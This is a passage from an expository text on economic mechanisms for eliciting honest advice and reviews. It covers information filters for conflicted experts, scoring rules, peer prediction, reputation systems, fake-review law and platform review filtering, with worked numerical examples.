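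The obedience calculation now applies to both the user and the expert. The user will follow the advice if it gives at least the payoff from choosing without information. The expert will pass the signal on honestly if doing so gives the expert at least as much as the better of two outcomes, the user always buying or never buying.

1. Start from the user's ideal rule. If the expert would pass its signals on honestly, stop.
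2. Otherwise, list the states in which the expert and the user want different things. For each, divide what the user would lose by giving way by what the expert would gain.
3. Give way in the cheapest state, then the next cheapest, until the expert is just willing to be honest. The last state may need only a partial concession, which the filter makes by randomising.
4. Check that the user still gets at least the no-information payoff. If not, no filter makes this expert useful.

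For the art dealer, the search ends at step 1 because the buyer's ideal rule gives the dealer a payoff of 1/3, compared with 0 from never selling and −1 from always selling.

The six-state example from the two-expert section needs a concession. The expert in that example gets a payoff of 1 when the user does what the expert wants and 0 otherwise.

| State | Expert wants | User wants | User's loss from giving way | User's best filter |
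|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no sale | no sale | | 0 |
| 2 | sale | sale | | 1 |
| 3 | sale | no sale | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | sale | no sale | 2.1 | 0 |
| 5 | no sale | sale | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | no sale | sale | 2 | 1 |

The expert gets their preferred outcome in two of the six states under the user's ideal rule, but in three under either fixed outcome. The filter must therefore side with the expert in one more state, and doing so in state 5 hurts the user least. The expert then sees "buy" in states 2 and 6 and "do not buy" in the other four. Each signal leaves the expert indifferent between the two outcomes, and so willing to report it truthfully. A small extra concession to the expert in state 3 would make honesty strictly better for them.

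This filter gives the user 3/2 on average, compared with 1 without advice, 7/6 from two fully informed experts and 5/3 from knowing the state. One partially informed expert is therefore worth more to the user here than two fully informed ones.

Arieli and colleagues also prove that a filter that helps the expert never hurts the user. If the user would follow a fully informed expert without a filter, the expert gets their favourite outcome in every state, so no filter can help the expert. If the user would ignore the expert, the user gets the no-information payoff. A filter can then help the expert only by persuading the user to listen, and the user will listen only if doing so gives them at least that payoff.

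The user may still gain nothing. The filter that is best for the dealer labels one convincing fake in five as an original. The buyer then meets five originals for every fake and exactly breaks even, while the dealer's payoff rises from 1/3 to 0.4. We find this filter by running the same algorithm with the roles reversed, starting from what the dealer wants and conceding to the buyer until the buyer will follow the dealer's advice.

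Filtering what an expert learns is useful only if it can change what the expert wants. No filter helps with a marketer who wants a sale in every state, because that marketer will want a sale after any signal.

Arieli and colleagues leave open how to find the best filter when the user has three or more options, but filters can achieve a lot there too. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the user chooses an amount between 0 and 1, and an expert with a bias of 0.1 could say only "low" or "high", which left a typical error of 0.18. Suppose instead that the expert learns only which fifth of the scale the quality lies in, and the user buys 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the report. An expert who learns that quality is in the middle fifth would like the user to buy 0.6. That is halfway between 0.5 and 0.7, so the expert has no reason to exaggerate. The typical error falls to 0.06. According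 to *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022), Maxim Ivanov worked out the best intervals for this setting in 2010.

### More than one expert

Two experts who see the same filtered signal need less persuading than one. Suppose the user buys only if both say "buy". Neither can cause a purchase alone, so the filter only has to make each of them want a purchase after the "buy" signal. If the user gains C(s) from a purchase in state s, the experts gain A(s) and B(s), and p(s) is the probability of the state, the platform solves

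maximise Σ p(s) · C(s) · r(s), subject to Σ p(s) · A(s) · r(s) ≥ 0 and Σ p(s) · B(s) · r(s) ≥ 0,

with every r(s) between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, with one variable per state. The platform solves a mirror-image program for the rule "buy unless both say no", runs the single-expert algorithm for each expert, and keeps the best result that the user would follow. A marketer paired with a rival remains useless, because no signal makes the rival want a purchase or the marketer want none.

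A platform with three fully informed experts who act alone doesn't need to limit what they know. Majority voting already gives the user the full value of knowing the state, so hiding information from the experts could only lower that value.

### Experts who can commit, and sellers who set prices

The dealer gained from the filter because it replaced a promise the dealer could not make. In *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, Ichihashi (2019) studies an expert who can make such promises by committing to a disclosure policy in advance, and a regulator who limits what the expert can find out. This expert never gains from the limit because the expert could already choose to disclose less.

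One of Ichihashi's examples is equivalent to the art dealer example with smaller losses. The buyer loses 1 on any fake, and the dealer loses 1 on an obvious one. The dealer recommends originals and convincing fakes. The buyer follows the recommendation and breaks even, while the dealer gets 2/3. If the regulator lets the dealer learn only whether the piece is an original, each gets 1/3, so the buyer now gains at the dealer's expense.

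In another example, an online shop advises a customer on a product whose value to the customer, compared with the alternative, is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2. The shop gains that value plus 2 from a sale, because it earns a payment of 2 and cares somewhat about its reputation. A fully informed shop recommends everything above −2, so the customer gains nothing on average. Suppose a privacy rule lets the shop learn only whether the value is above or below −1. Products below −1 have an average value of −2, so the shop gains nothing on average by selling them and is willing to advise against them. The customer's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.3, and the shop's falls from 1.6 to 1.5.

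Ichihashi proves that with two options, whenever a limit can help the user, the best limit is the information the user would design for the expert if the expert made the decision. The algorithm above solves the same problem. If only two states are possible, limiting a committed expert's information never helps the user, however many options there are.

A seller can also use information to set prices. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) considers a monopolist with no production costs whose customers value the product at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, in equal numbers. A seller who knows only this distribution charges everyone 3. A seller who knows each customer's value charges exactly that, so customers gain nothing from buying. Alternatively, an intermediary could sort 75 customers into three groups and tell the seller only which group each belongs to.

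| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In group A, prices of 1 and 3 both bring in 27, so the seller is willing to charge 1. In group B, prices of 2 and 3 bring in equal revenue, so the seller is willing to charge 2. Everybody buys, the seller still earns 135, and the customers' total gain doubles from 45 to 90.

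Partial information can also harm customers. Bergemann and colleagues show that other groupings leave the seller's profit unchanged and the customers with nothing, and that every division of the gains between these extremes is possible. Under the helpful grouping, some customers who value the product at 5 pay 1 and others who value it equally pay 3, so customers who understood the grouping would have a reason to disguise their tastes.

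### Keeping the expert in the dark

These results depend on the expert not learning more. A dealer whose buyer trusts them could have the fakes examined in secret and sell the convincing ones, which would raise the dealer's average payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 and lower the buyer's from 1/3 to −4/3. A buyer who suspects this stops buying. Lyu and Suen study experts who publicly announce what they will investigate and then report whatever they like. If experts can also investigate further in secret, honest reporting requires that they not gain from doing so and then misreporting. Fewer outcomes are then possible, and an expert can end up worse off for being able to learn more.

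Reviewers rarely agree to know less about quality, but some publications keep them from knowing which product they have a stake in. Suppose a tester earns a commission on one of two laptops. If the laptops are unlabelled, each is equally likely to be the one that earns the commission, so the tester, like the marketer with equal commissions, has no reason to favour the worse one. The platform does not need to know which brand pays the commission, whereas the filters above require it to know the expert's payoffs in every state.

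*Wine Spectator* tells its tasters only the general type of wine and the vintage, and records their scores before anyone uncovers the bottles. Despite these precautions, *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?* (Reuter, 2009) found the small advantage for advertisers' wines described earlier, just under one point on a scale from 50 to 100. Retasting may account for part of it, because knowledge of the producer can influence scores at that stage. Advertisers were no more likely than others to win the magazine's awards, where editors have more discretion. Reuter concluded that the magazine largely shields its reviewers, although the study has no scores from the same tasters with the labels showing. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington) lists other distortions that hiding the label doesn't remove, such as the order of tasting and the temperature of the wine.

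There is better evidence on when to tell advisers about their commission. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, found that advisers who learned which investment paid them before evaluating the options gave more biased advice than those who learned afterwards. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let advisers choose the order. Advisers earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product out of two, and saw one clue about the quality of one of them. When the choice cost money, 30% paid to see the clue first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Among advisers with a conflict of interest who got the order they wanted, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked for the clue first. There was no such gap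 among advisers who did not get the order they wanted. A platform therefore does better to set the order itself than to let advisers choose.

These results do not confirm the filter theory. Every adviser knew the commission before making a recommendation, and the expert in the theory would lie regardless of when they learned it. The order matters because people who have already formed an honest opinion find it harder to talk themselves out of it.

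Hosts and guests on Airbnb review each other, and in one experiment neither could read the other's review until both had written theirs. According to *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, this led to more reviews and less trading of favours, but the researchers detected no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples.

Hiding the brand is impossible when reviewers buy the product themselves, as most do on open sites. It also conceals things users care about, such as the maker's repair service. Hiding the commission is hard in practice. Nieman Lab reported that Wirecutter, the *New York Times*' product-review site, has told readers its writers don't know which companies pay it when they make their picks. FAIR, a media watchdog, objected in 2021 that staff could hardly miss how many of the site's links lead to Amazon. A former intern at the *Strategist*, *New York* magazine's shopping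 site, recalled in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that Amazon supplied more than 80% of that site's money.

Nieman Lab also distinguished two conflicts of interest at such sites: some retailers pay a larger cut than others, and favourable reviews sell more than unfavourable ones. Hiding commission rates from testers can at best remove the first. A tester who does not know which product pays most still knows that recommending a product earns money and advising readers to buy nothing does not. Like the marketer with equal commissions, the tester may therefore recommend something even when every product is bad.

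## Paying experts and keeping their track records

Rules that use only the recommendation as a reward can keep reviewers' reports honest but still give them too little reason to test carefully. Money or reputation can provide that reason if the platform rewards accuracy and not just posting. Slashdot, a news site, gives users "karma" points for rating other people's comments, and its staff noticed some users entering ratings faster than anyone could read the comments.

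### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that pays experts according to how their forecast compares with what happens later. Suppose a reviewer states the probability r that a laptop will still work in two years. Two years later the platform pays

100 − 100 · (r − x)² dollars,

where x is 1 if the laptop works and 0 if it does not. This is the quadratic or Brier rule, which Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), in *Collective Revelation*, use as their standard example.

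A reviewer who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = $79. Claiming 100% would bring $70 on average, and claiming 50% would bring $75. Misreporting a belief by d lowers the expected payment by 100d² dollars, so honesty always pays best on average. This result depends on the squares in the payment rule. If the platform instead paid 100r dollars for a laptop that works and 100(1 − r) for one that fails, the same reviewer would expect $58 for reporting 70% and $70 for claiming 100%.

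The rule also rewards reviewers for testing products. A reviewer who has not tried the laptop and thinks its chances are even expects $75. If a weekend of testing would let the reviewer predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, the expected payment rises to $91, so the testing is worth $16 to the reviewer.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

The $79 does not account for anything else the reviewer might earn. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies forecasts that determine a decision the expert cares about.

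Suppose a product is worth +1 to the user if good and −3 if bad, so the platform should recommend it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The platform pays the expert by the quadratic rule, and the expert also earns a $10 commission on a sale. An expert who thinks the probability is 60% expects to earn $76 by reporting that estimate. Reporting 75% lowers the expected payment to $73.75 but adds the commission, for a total of $83.75. Every expert whose actual estimate is between about 43% and 75% will report 75%, and at the bottom of that range the user loses about 1.26 per purchase on average.

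The platform can fix this by subtracting $10 from the payment whenever it recommends buying. The expert's total income is then 100 − 100(r − x)² whatever the platform decides, so the expert again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that keeps such an expert honest is an ordinary scoring rule minus the expert's gain from the decision the report leads to.

How much this costs depends on what the expert could get by staying silent. If the expert thinks the platform might recommend the product anyway, silence could be worth $10, and the expert must expect at least that much from taking part. Under the cheapest rule that guarantees this, the platform pays the expert the difference between what they would have earned from their favourite decision and what they earned from the actual one. The marketer gets no payment from the platform after a sale and $10 after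 a recommendation not to buy. This leaves the expert with no reason to lie, but also no added reason to be honest. If 1,000 readers follow the recommendation, each honest "do not buy" costs the platform $10,000. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts whose interests are close to their own or whose stake is small. This is often possible inside a company, for example when a division head forecasts demand for a new product.

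The platform also has to know how much the expert gains from a sale. Suppose it deducts $8 when the commission is really $10. The expert still gains $2 from a sale and will exaggerate if their real figure is between about 61% and 75%, since a larger lie would lose them more than $2 in scoring payments. The resulting purchases do less harm, because a user is nearly indifferent about a product close to the 75% line. Multiplying the scoring payments by ten narrows the range to figures above about 70.5%. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and suggests making the scoring rule most sensitive near the points where the decision changes.

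### Guarantees and tips

Boutilier's platform pays for honesty with its own money. Sellers and customers can also make promises to each other, such as a refund for a defective product or a tip for a successful repair. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, October 2026) analyses promises of this kind between one expert and one user. Before anyone knows the state, either or both can commit to payments that depend on the state and on what the user does. They can promise to pay each other or to give up money that nobody receives, as with a fine. The expert then learns the state and advises the user. After the user acts, someone verifies the state and enforces the promises.

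With a guarantee, the lone marketer can make sales that were impossible with words alone. Suppose each sale is worth 1 to the marketer, who promises to refund 2 if the product proves bad. The marketer would then lose 1 by selling a bad product, so the marketer recommends only good ones and the user can believe the recommendations. The marketer and the user each get 0.5 on average, and the marketer never has to pay a refund.

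The marketer can do better by publicly committing to a lottery in which the refund applies two times in three, and privately learning the result before giving advice. The marketer then sells every good product and one bad product in three. A user who hears "buy" is 75% sure that the product is good and breaks even, while the marketer's average rises to 2/3. Geffner proves that with such lotteries an expert can always do as well as in persuasion with commitment, even though the expert promises only payments, not honesty. With two options, the best lottery needs at most two sets of terms, which differ in a single state, and a fast algorithm finds it. Finding the best guarantee without a lottery is computationally intractable when there are many states.

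Customers can also correct an expert's incentives by promising a tip. If a technician earns $40 more from selling a new appliance than from repairing the old one, and a successful repair saves the customer $100, the customer can promise a $40 tip for a repair that works and keep the other $60. The customer should promise a tip whenever the right choice is worth more to them than it costs the expert.

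When both sides can make promises, the result depends on who goes first. Geffner measures the result by the combined payoff of the expert and the user.

| Who commits first | Can the highest combined payoff always be reached? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | No | Can be worse than if the user ignored all advice and nobody promised anything |
| Expert | No | Never worse than the best single choice made in every state |
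| User | Yes | Can be worse than if the user ignored all advice and nobody promised anything |

Promises to pay fines can lower the combined payoff of the expert and the user. Consider an example with two equally likely states and two options, A and B. The expert gets 4 if the user chooses A and nothing otherwise. The user gets 4 from A in state 1, 2 from B in state 2, and nothing otherwise. Without promises, the user always chooses A, and their combined payoff averages 6. Suppose both promise to pay a fine if the user chooses A in state 2, with the expert paying 5 and the user 12. The expert then recommends A in state 1 and B in state 2, the user follows, and the average total falls to 5. The user gains 1 and the expert loses 2. The expert cannot avoid this loss by withdrawing the promise, because the user might then ignore the advice and always choose B to avoid the fine of 12. If the user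 commits first, the total in this example can fall as low as 2.

Promises can also fail to produce an available improvement. Suppose the expert and the user want different options in both of two equally likely states, and getting their way is worth 3 to the expert and 2 to the user. The total is highest, at 3, if the expert always gets their way and compensates the user. If both commit at once, or the expert commits first, the total never exceeds 2.5, which is the total when the user always chooses the same option. The expert does not need to pay for everything, and the user does better by accepting money without promising anything in return. If the user commits first, they can promise to pay large fines for ignoring the advice, and the expert's best bargain is then the efficient one.

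A marketplace that sets the order therefore has to choose between protecting people from a bad outcome and making the best outcome possible. The theory places no limit on fines, but a promise to pay 12 would deter nobody if the person making it could not pay. The theory also requires a state that somebody can verify, such as whether a machine runs, which a repair shop can show. Nobody will certify whether a hotel was pleasant.

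### Paying for agreement, corrected for surprise

Even if nobody can check the truth, a platform can compare one review with another. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed this method, called peer prediction, for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a reviewer has a good impression of 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones.

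A reviewer with a good impression thinks there is a 71% probability that a second reviewer will also have one. After a bad impression, the probability falls to 54%. As with Gerardi and colleagues' random checks, simply rewarding agreement would fail, because even a disappointed reviewer is more likely to match the second reviewer by saying "good".

Miller and colleagues' solution is to treat each review as a forecast of the other. If the first reviewer says "good", the platform records a 71% forecast that the second will say "good", and if the first says "bad", it records 54%. It then pays the first reviewer by a scoring rule. With the quadratic rule, the payments are:

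| | Second reviewer says "good" | Second reviewer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer says "good"** | $91.70 | $49.40 |
| **First reviewer says "bad"** | $78.40 | $71.30 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a disappointed reviewer expects $75.10 for reporting disappointment and $72.00 for hiding it, while a satisfied reviewer expects $79.50 for reporting satisfaction and $76.40 for denying it. Honesty therefore pays more in both cases, and the reviewer needs only to trust the platform's calculation.

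The reward for honesty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst payments. A reviewer who never tries the product and says "good" can expect to earn $76.90, while one who tries it and reports honestly can expect $78.00, only $1.10 more. If trying the product takes $5 worth of effort, the platform has to multiply all the payments by nearly five, which widens the gap between the best and worst payments from $42 to almost $200. Larger payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest. If a disappointed reviewer would earn $10 by praising the product, the payments have to be more than three times as large to keep the review honest. Unlike Boutilier's rule, this method requires the platform to know only the largest bribe it has to outweigh, but it also raises payments to reviewers who have no bribe.

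Honest reviewing is again only one of several equilibria. If every reviewer says "good" regardless of the product, each earns $91.70, and one who says "bad" instead earns $78.40. If every reviewer says "bad", each earns $71.30, and one who says "good" instead earns $49.40. Both are therefore equilibria, although the reviews contain no information. Reviewers also earn about $14 more when everyone says "good" than when everyone is honest, and they don't have to try the product.

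The platform can remove the extra profit by balancing its budget. It charges each reviewer the amount earned by a second reviewer, whose payment the first cannot affect. The payments then add up to zero, so reviewers as a group cannot raise their total payment by colluding. However, saying "good" every time remains an equilibrium and saves effort. Miller and colleagues also suggest picking the second reviewer at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two people to coordinate, and sending an outside expert to check products with suspicious review patterns.

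The last reviewer of a product poses a different problem, because there is no later review to score theirs against. That reviewer has no reason to be careful, so the one before has no reliable review to predict and loses the incentive too, and so on back to the first. The platform can prevent this by grouping the last three reviewers in a ring, scoring each against the next, and keeping their reports secret until all three are in.

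### Asking reviewers what others will say

The payments in the table depend on the platform knowing how often reviewers like each kind of product, which it can estimate from past ratings. The estimates may be wrong for a new type of product, or when reviewers know something the platform does not, and a reviewer may then earn more by reporting something slightly different from their true opinion.

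Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the problem by also asking respondents to predict how others will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. In Miller and colleagues' example, about 55% of honest reviewers would call a low-quality product "bad", while their predictions would average about 38%, so "bad" is the surprisingly common answer. For a high-quality product, 85% would say "good" against an average prediction of about 69%, so "good" is the surprisingly common answer. A disappointed reviewer thinks the product is 79% likely to be of low quality, so they expect "bad" to score well even though they expect most people to say "good". If everybody says "good" and predicts that everybody will, no answer is more common than predicted, so the conspiracy that pays best under peer prediction earns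 nothing under Prelec's method.

Goel and colleagues added a way to give more weight to reviewers who know more. Each reviewer gives an estimate and says how it would change after imaginary new evidence. For example, two reviewers may both think that 60% of a model's units are reliable, one based on ten units and the other on two hundred. If told to imagine ten more units that all worked, the first would move to 80% and the second only to about 62%. The platform infers from these answers how much each has seen and scores each against the experience of the others. This requires the reviewers' evidence to be independent, because the platform would count a unit twice if two of them tested it.

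All these methods handle short answers better than essays. Miller and colleagues observe that a full account of a restaurant meal may run to pages, and a scoring rule for such accounts would need a probability for every text that another diner might write. They show that star ratings can be honest summaries of a finer impression when there are only two kinds of product and the platform chooses suitable cut-offs between stars, but they leave the general case open. They also warn that reviewers who can predict their peers' opinions may report those instead of their own. For example, an economist on a panel with computer scientists may report a guess at the computer scientists' opinion. Asking reviewers for their own opinion and their guess separately reduces this temptation.

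### Reputation for accuracy

Many reviewers work for reputation rather than money. Readers compare a critic's verdicts with what they later learn about the products and adjust their trust accordingly. This process rewards something different from a scoring rule, though it resembles one that no one has to administer.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found in *Reputational cheap talk* that an expert who wants to appear well informed typically does not want to report honestly. The disappointed critic described earlier, whose impressions are right 80% of the time, will report them honestly only if the initial probability that the product is good lies between 20% and 80%. Readers therefore learn least about products that everyone already expects to be good or bad. Readers reward the critic for being right, whereas the scoring rule in peer prediction would treat the critic's "bad" as only a mild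 forecast.

Concern for reputation also keeps experts from conveying how strong their opinions are. In *Professional Advice*, an earlier paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, the expert's evidence varies continuously in strength, and the expert can choose from any number of messages. In equilibrium the expert uses at most two, so even with a five-star scale, readers would learn which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

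In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), a laboratory study, participants reported on an uncertain event to evaluators, who then judged how well informed they were. Misreporting was widespread even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. Evaluators struggled to work out the reporters' strategies, and they gave more credit for accuracy when reporters were more likely to be misreporting, which is the opposite of what the theory recommends. When a computer replaced the evaluators, reporters learned to respond to it, and they reported truthfully if the event was highly uncertain and the computer treated their reports as truthful.

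### Limiting the influence of unproven raters

A platform can keep raters' track records itself and use them to decide how much each rater counts. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a system that predicts how much a user will like an item, based on other people's ratings. The system records how each rater changes the prediction and, once the user has rated the item, checks whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It limits each rater's influence so that the harm they could do on the next item never exceeds the good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance.

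Suppose the system starts from a 50% chance that the user will like an item and measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A new rater wants to raise the prediction to 90%. That would raise the error by 0.56, from 0.25 to 0.81, if the user disliked the item. With a starting allowance of 0.01, the rater can move the prediction only to about 51%. If the user likes the item, the error falls by almost 0.01, and the rater's allowance nearly doubles. A rater who is right every time on similar items has full influence after seven of them. With a starting allowance a tenth as large, it takes three or four more items.

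The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. An attacker with n accounts can then add no more than c to the system's error across all items. This holds even if the attacker rates accurately for a while before giving misleading ratings, because the misleading ratings can only undo the good already done. An honest rater loses some influence at the start because of this protection, and the loss grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that every system with the same protection must discard about that much influence, since it takes many ratings to tell a knowledgeable newcomer from someone guessing at random. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the system has to ignore everyone.

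Wagman and Conitzer's voting rule always limits each vote by the same amount, while in Resnick and Sami's system a rater who proves useful gains influence. Their guarantee covers total prediction error, though, not money lost. A marketer could gain influence by rating a hundred cheap products accurately and then use it to promote one expensive product, leaving total error no worse but users poorer. Resnick and Sami point out that they count only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker who foresees how the software will react to later ratings may do further damage that the guarantee doesn't cover. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* extends the idea to people who decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol protects every group of honest users at once, including groups whose tastes conflict, and the loss to each user does not depend on the number of users.

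### Each user's own record

Track records can also discipline platforms. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that a user's AI agent collect recommendations from several competing platforms and use that user's own experience to correct their claims. Each platform reports how well an item suits the user on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent subtracts the platform's average past exaggeration, uses the corrected scores to choose a recommendation with some randomness, and updates the chosen platform's record once the user has tried the item. Suppose a platform always claims 0.9 but the user's experience is always 0.6. If the agent gives each new experience half the weight, it subtracts nothing the first time, 0.15 the second and 0.225 the third, and the corrected score gets close to 0.6 after a few more purchases.

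Without such records, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match and the user chooses at random. With them, the agent learns to discount steady exaggeration, so it does no lasting harm, but varying exaggeration is harder to correct. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average payoff can fall below what accurate descriptions would give. One term of the bound grows with the number of platforms and shrinks with the number of purchases, and the other depends on how much each platform's exaggeration varies. For example, with ten platforms, moderately random choices (a noise level of 0.2), exaggeration that varies by 0.02 and half the weight on each new experience, the bound still allows a shortfall of 0.15 after 365 purchases.

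These records exclude other people's reviews, so fake reviewers cannot corrupt them, but the user has to learn about every platform by buying from it. Suppose a user leaves a platform whose items are worth 0.5 for a market of fifty platforms. One offers items worth 1, 48 offer worthless items, and all fifty claim their items are perfect. Over the first 25 purchases, the user's average payoff is at most 0.06. In simulations with artificial data, users were better off than if they had stayed on their original platform. In simulations built on Amazon data, the records helped correct exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed.

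### Experiments with rewards for reviewing

Some marketplaces get plenty of reviews without paying for them. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999 in which users left feedback more than half the time. But buyers who leave reviews are not typical of all buyers, and payment might persuade the others to review.

*The determinants of online review informativeness* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2017) reports an experiment in which Airbnb offered randomly chosen guests a $25 coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews yet. The coupon produced more reviews, and these were more negative on average than those in the control group, which suggests that guests with worse experiences are otherwise less likely to leave a review. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) found that the additional reviews temporarily increased bookings, but for shorter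 stays. The 2022 version of that study, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, found no effect on nights sold or revenue, and found that the quality of transactions fell at the listings in the programme.

The coupon went to anyone who wrote a review, whatever it said, so the experiment tests payment for quantity, not the scoring rules above. It shows, though, that more reviews, and less flattering ones, don't necessarily improve people's choices. The Airbnb experiment with hidden reviews also had no detectable effect on market outcomes. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, attribute the extra reviews in that experiment to users' curiosity about what the other side had written and their wish to have their own feedback appear. Ratings also fell, as expected if people were more candid.

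## How working platforms filter and weight reviews

Most review sites take the reviews people offer and decide which ones count, how much each counts and what the reader sees, rather than scoring or paying reviewers by formula. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, surveys the field evidence on how this goes wrong. He treats each review as the product's true reputation plus an error, and sorts the errors by their effect on the average. Fake reviews and unrepresentative reviewers push the average in one direction, differences in taste and luck scatter the reviews around it, and reviewers who copy earlier reviewers make the errors correlated. Collecting more reviews removes only the scatter. Sterner's main finding is that a measure against one kind of error often makes another kind worse.

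### Who may post

A site can accept reviews only from people who bought the product, as Expedia did for hotels. Sterner points out that such strict checks reduce participation, which makes the average rating noisier, and the people who still post may be less typical of buyers.

Suppose a product deserves 3 stars, honest ratings average 3 stars with a standard deviation of one star, and one review in ten is a fake five-star review. The fakes raise the average rating by 0.2 stars, regardless of the number of reviews. Suppose also that checking whether reviewers bought the product stops every fake, but is inconvenient enough to cut the number of reviews to a quarter.

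| Reviews without a check | Typical error in the average | Reviews with a check | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 250 | 0.06 |

The check makes the average much more accurate for popular products but less accurate for products with few reviews, where each fake review moves the average most.

### What the law forbids

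The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all ban fake reviews, but they place the burden on different parties. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule, in force since October 2024, mainly targets sellers. It prohibits writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. That last ban would cover the Amazon sellers who gave refunds for five-star reviews. Companies that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties, but it largely does not apply to sites that only host other people's reviews.

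Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has also required platforms that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. In 2025, it used older powers to obtain undertakings from Google and Amazon to do more against fake reviews.

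The EU's rules, which have applied since May 2022, rely more on disclosure. A trader that shows reviews must say whether and how it makes sure that they come from people who bought or used the product. It is illegal to claim that they do without taking reasonable steps to check, or to commission fake reviews.

A duty to remove fakes still leaves the platform to work out which reviews are fake.

### Reviews that do not count

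After people post reviews, Yelp's software recommends some and moves the rest to a separate list, which readers can open but which does not affect the business's star rating. On a business page archived in 2015, Yelp said that the software used dozens of signals of quality, reliability and activity on the site, and that advertising played no part. By 2020 it said the software used hundreds of signals. Yelp recommended 78% of the roughly 21 million reviews people contributed in 2024 and did not recommend 18%. Its staff removed another 3%, and reviewers withdrew about 2% themselves.

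A review on the separate list may be genuine. Data Doctors' *What Everyone Should Know About Yelp Reviews* quotes Yelp's explanation that many come from real customers "who we just don't know much about". A regular customer who joins Yelp only to praise a favourite café looks much like a fake account with one review.

Any filter therefore makes two kinds of error. It drops some honest reviews and keeps some false ones. How serious each error is depends on how common fakes are to begin with, and the studies in Sterner's survey put their share anywhere from 5% to 33%. Suppose a filter catches 80% of fake reviews and wrongly sets aside 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 reviews, the result is:

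| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes set aside | Honest reviews set aside | Honest share of those set aside | Fake share of those that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% | 1% |
| 15% | 120 | 85 | 41% | 4% |
| 33% | 264 | 67 | 20% | 10% |

In the first row, the filter removes 80% of fake reviews and keeps 90% of honest ones, but a reviewer whose review is removed is still probably honest.

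The filter in the middle row sets aside about a fifth of all reviews, much as Yelp does, but that share is weak evidence of accuracy. If only 5% of reviews were fake, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly rejected 17% of the honest ones would also set aside about a fifth of all reviews, and nearly four in five of its rejections would be mistakes.

Other published totals have the same limitation. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* reports that the company blocked or removed more than 240 million rule-breaking reviews on Maps in 2024, most of them before anyone saw them. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that users shared more than a billion reviews in 2025. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025 and closed more than a million accounts, 138% more than the year before. Such an increase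 could come from more fraud, better detection or a lower threshold for suspicion.

Sterner adds two reasons to expect the errors to persist. Software that looks for outliers works well against coordinated fakes, but it also flags honest people with unusual opinions. Generative AI reduces the work of writing a fake more than the work of catching one, so a filter with fixed rules gets worse over time.

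### Averages under attack

Some fake reviews will get past the filter, so it matters how the site combines the remaining ratings. Suppose a product has ten honest ratings and a seller adds three fake ones at the top of the scale. The table compares the mean, the median (the middle rating) and a trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest ratings before averaging.

| Ten honest ratings | Mean, before and after | Median, before and after | Trimmed mean, before and after |
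|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement, out of 100: 58, 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62 | 60 → 69.2 | 60 → 61 | 60 → 60.7 |
| Some spread, in stars: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3 → 3.46 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3.43 |
| Split opinion, in stars: five 1s and five 5s | 3 → 3.46 | 3 → 5 | 3 → 3.86 |

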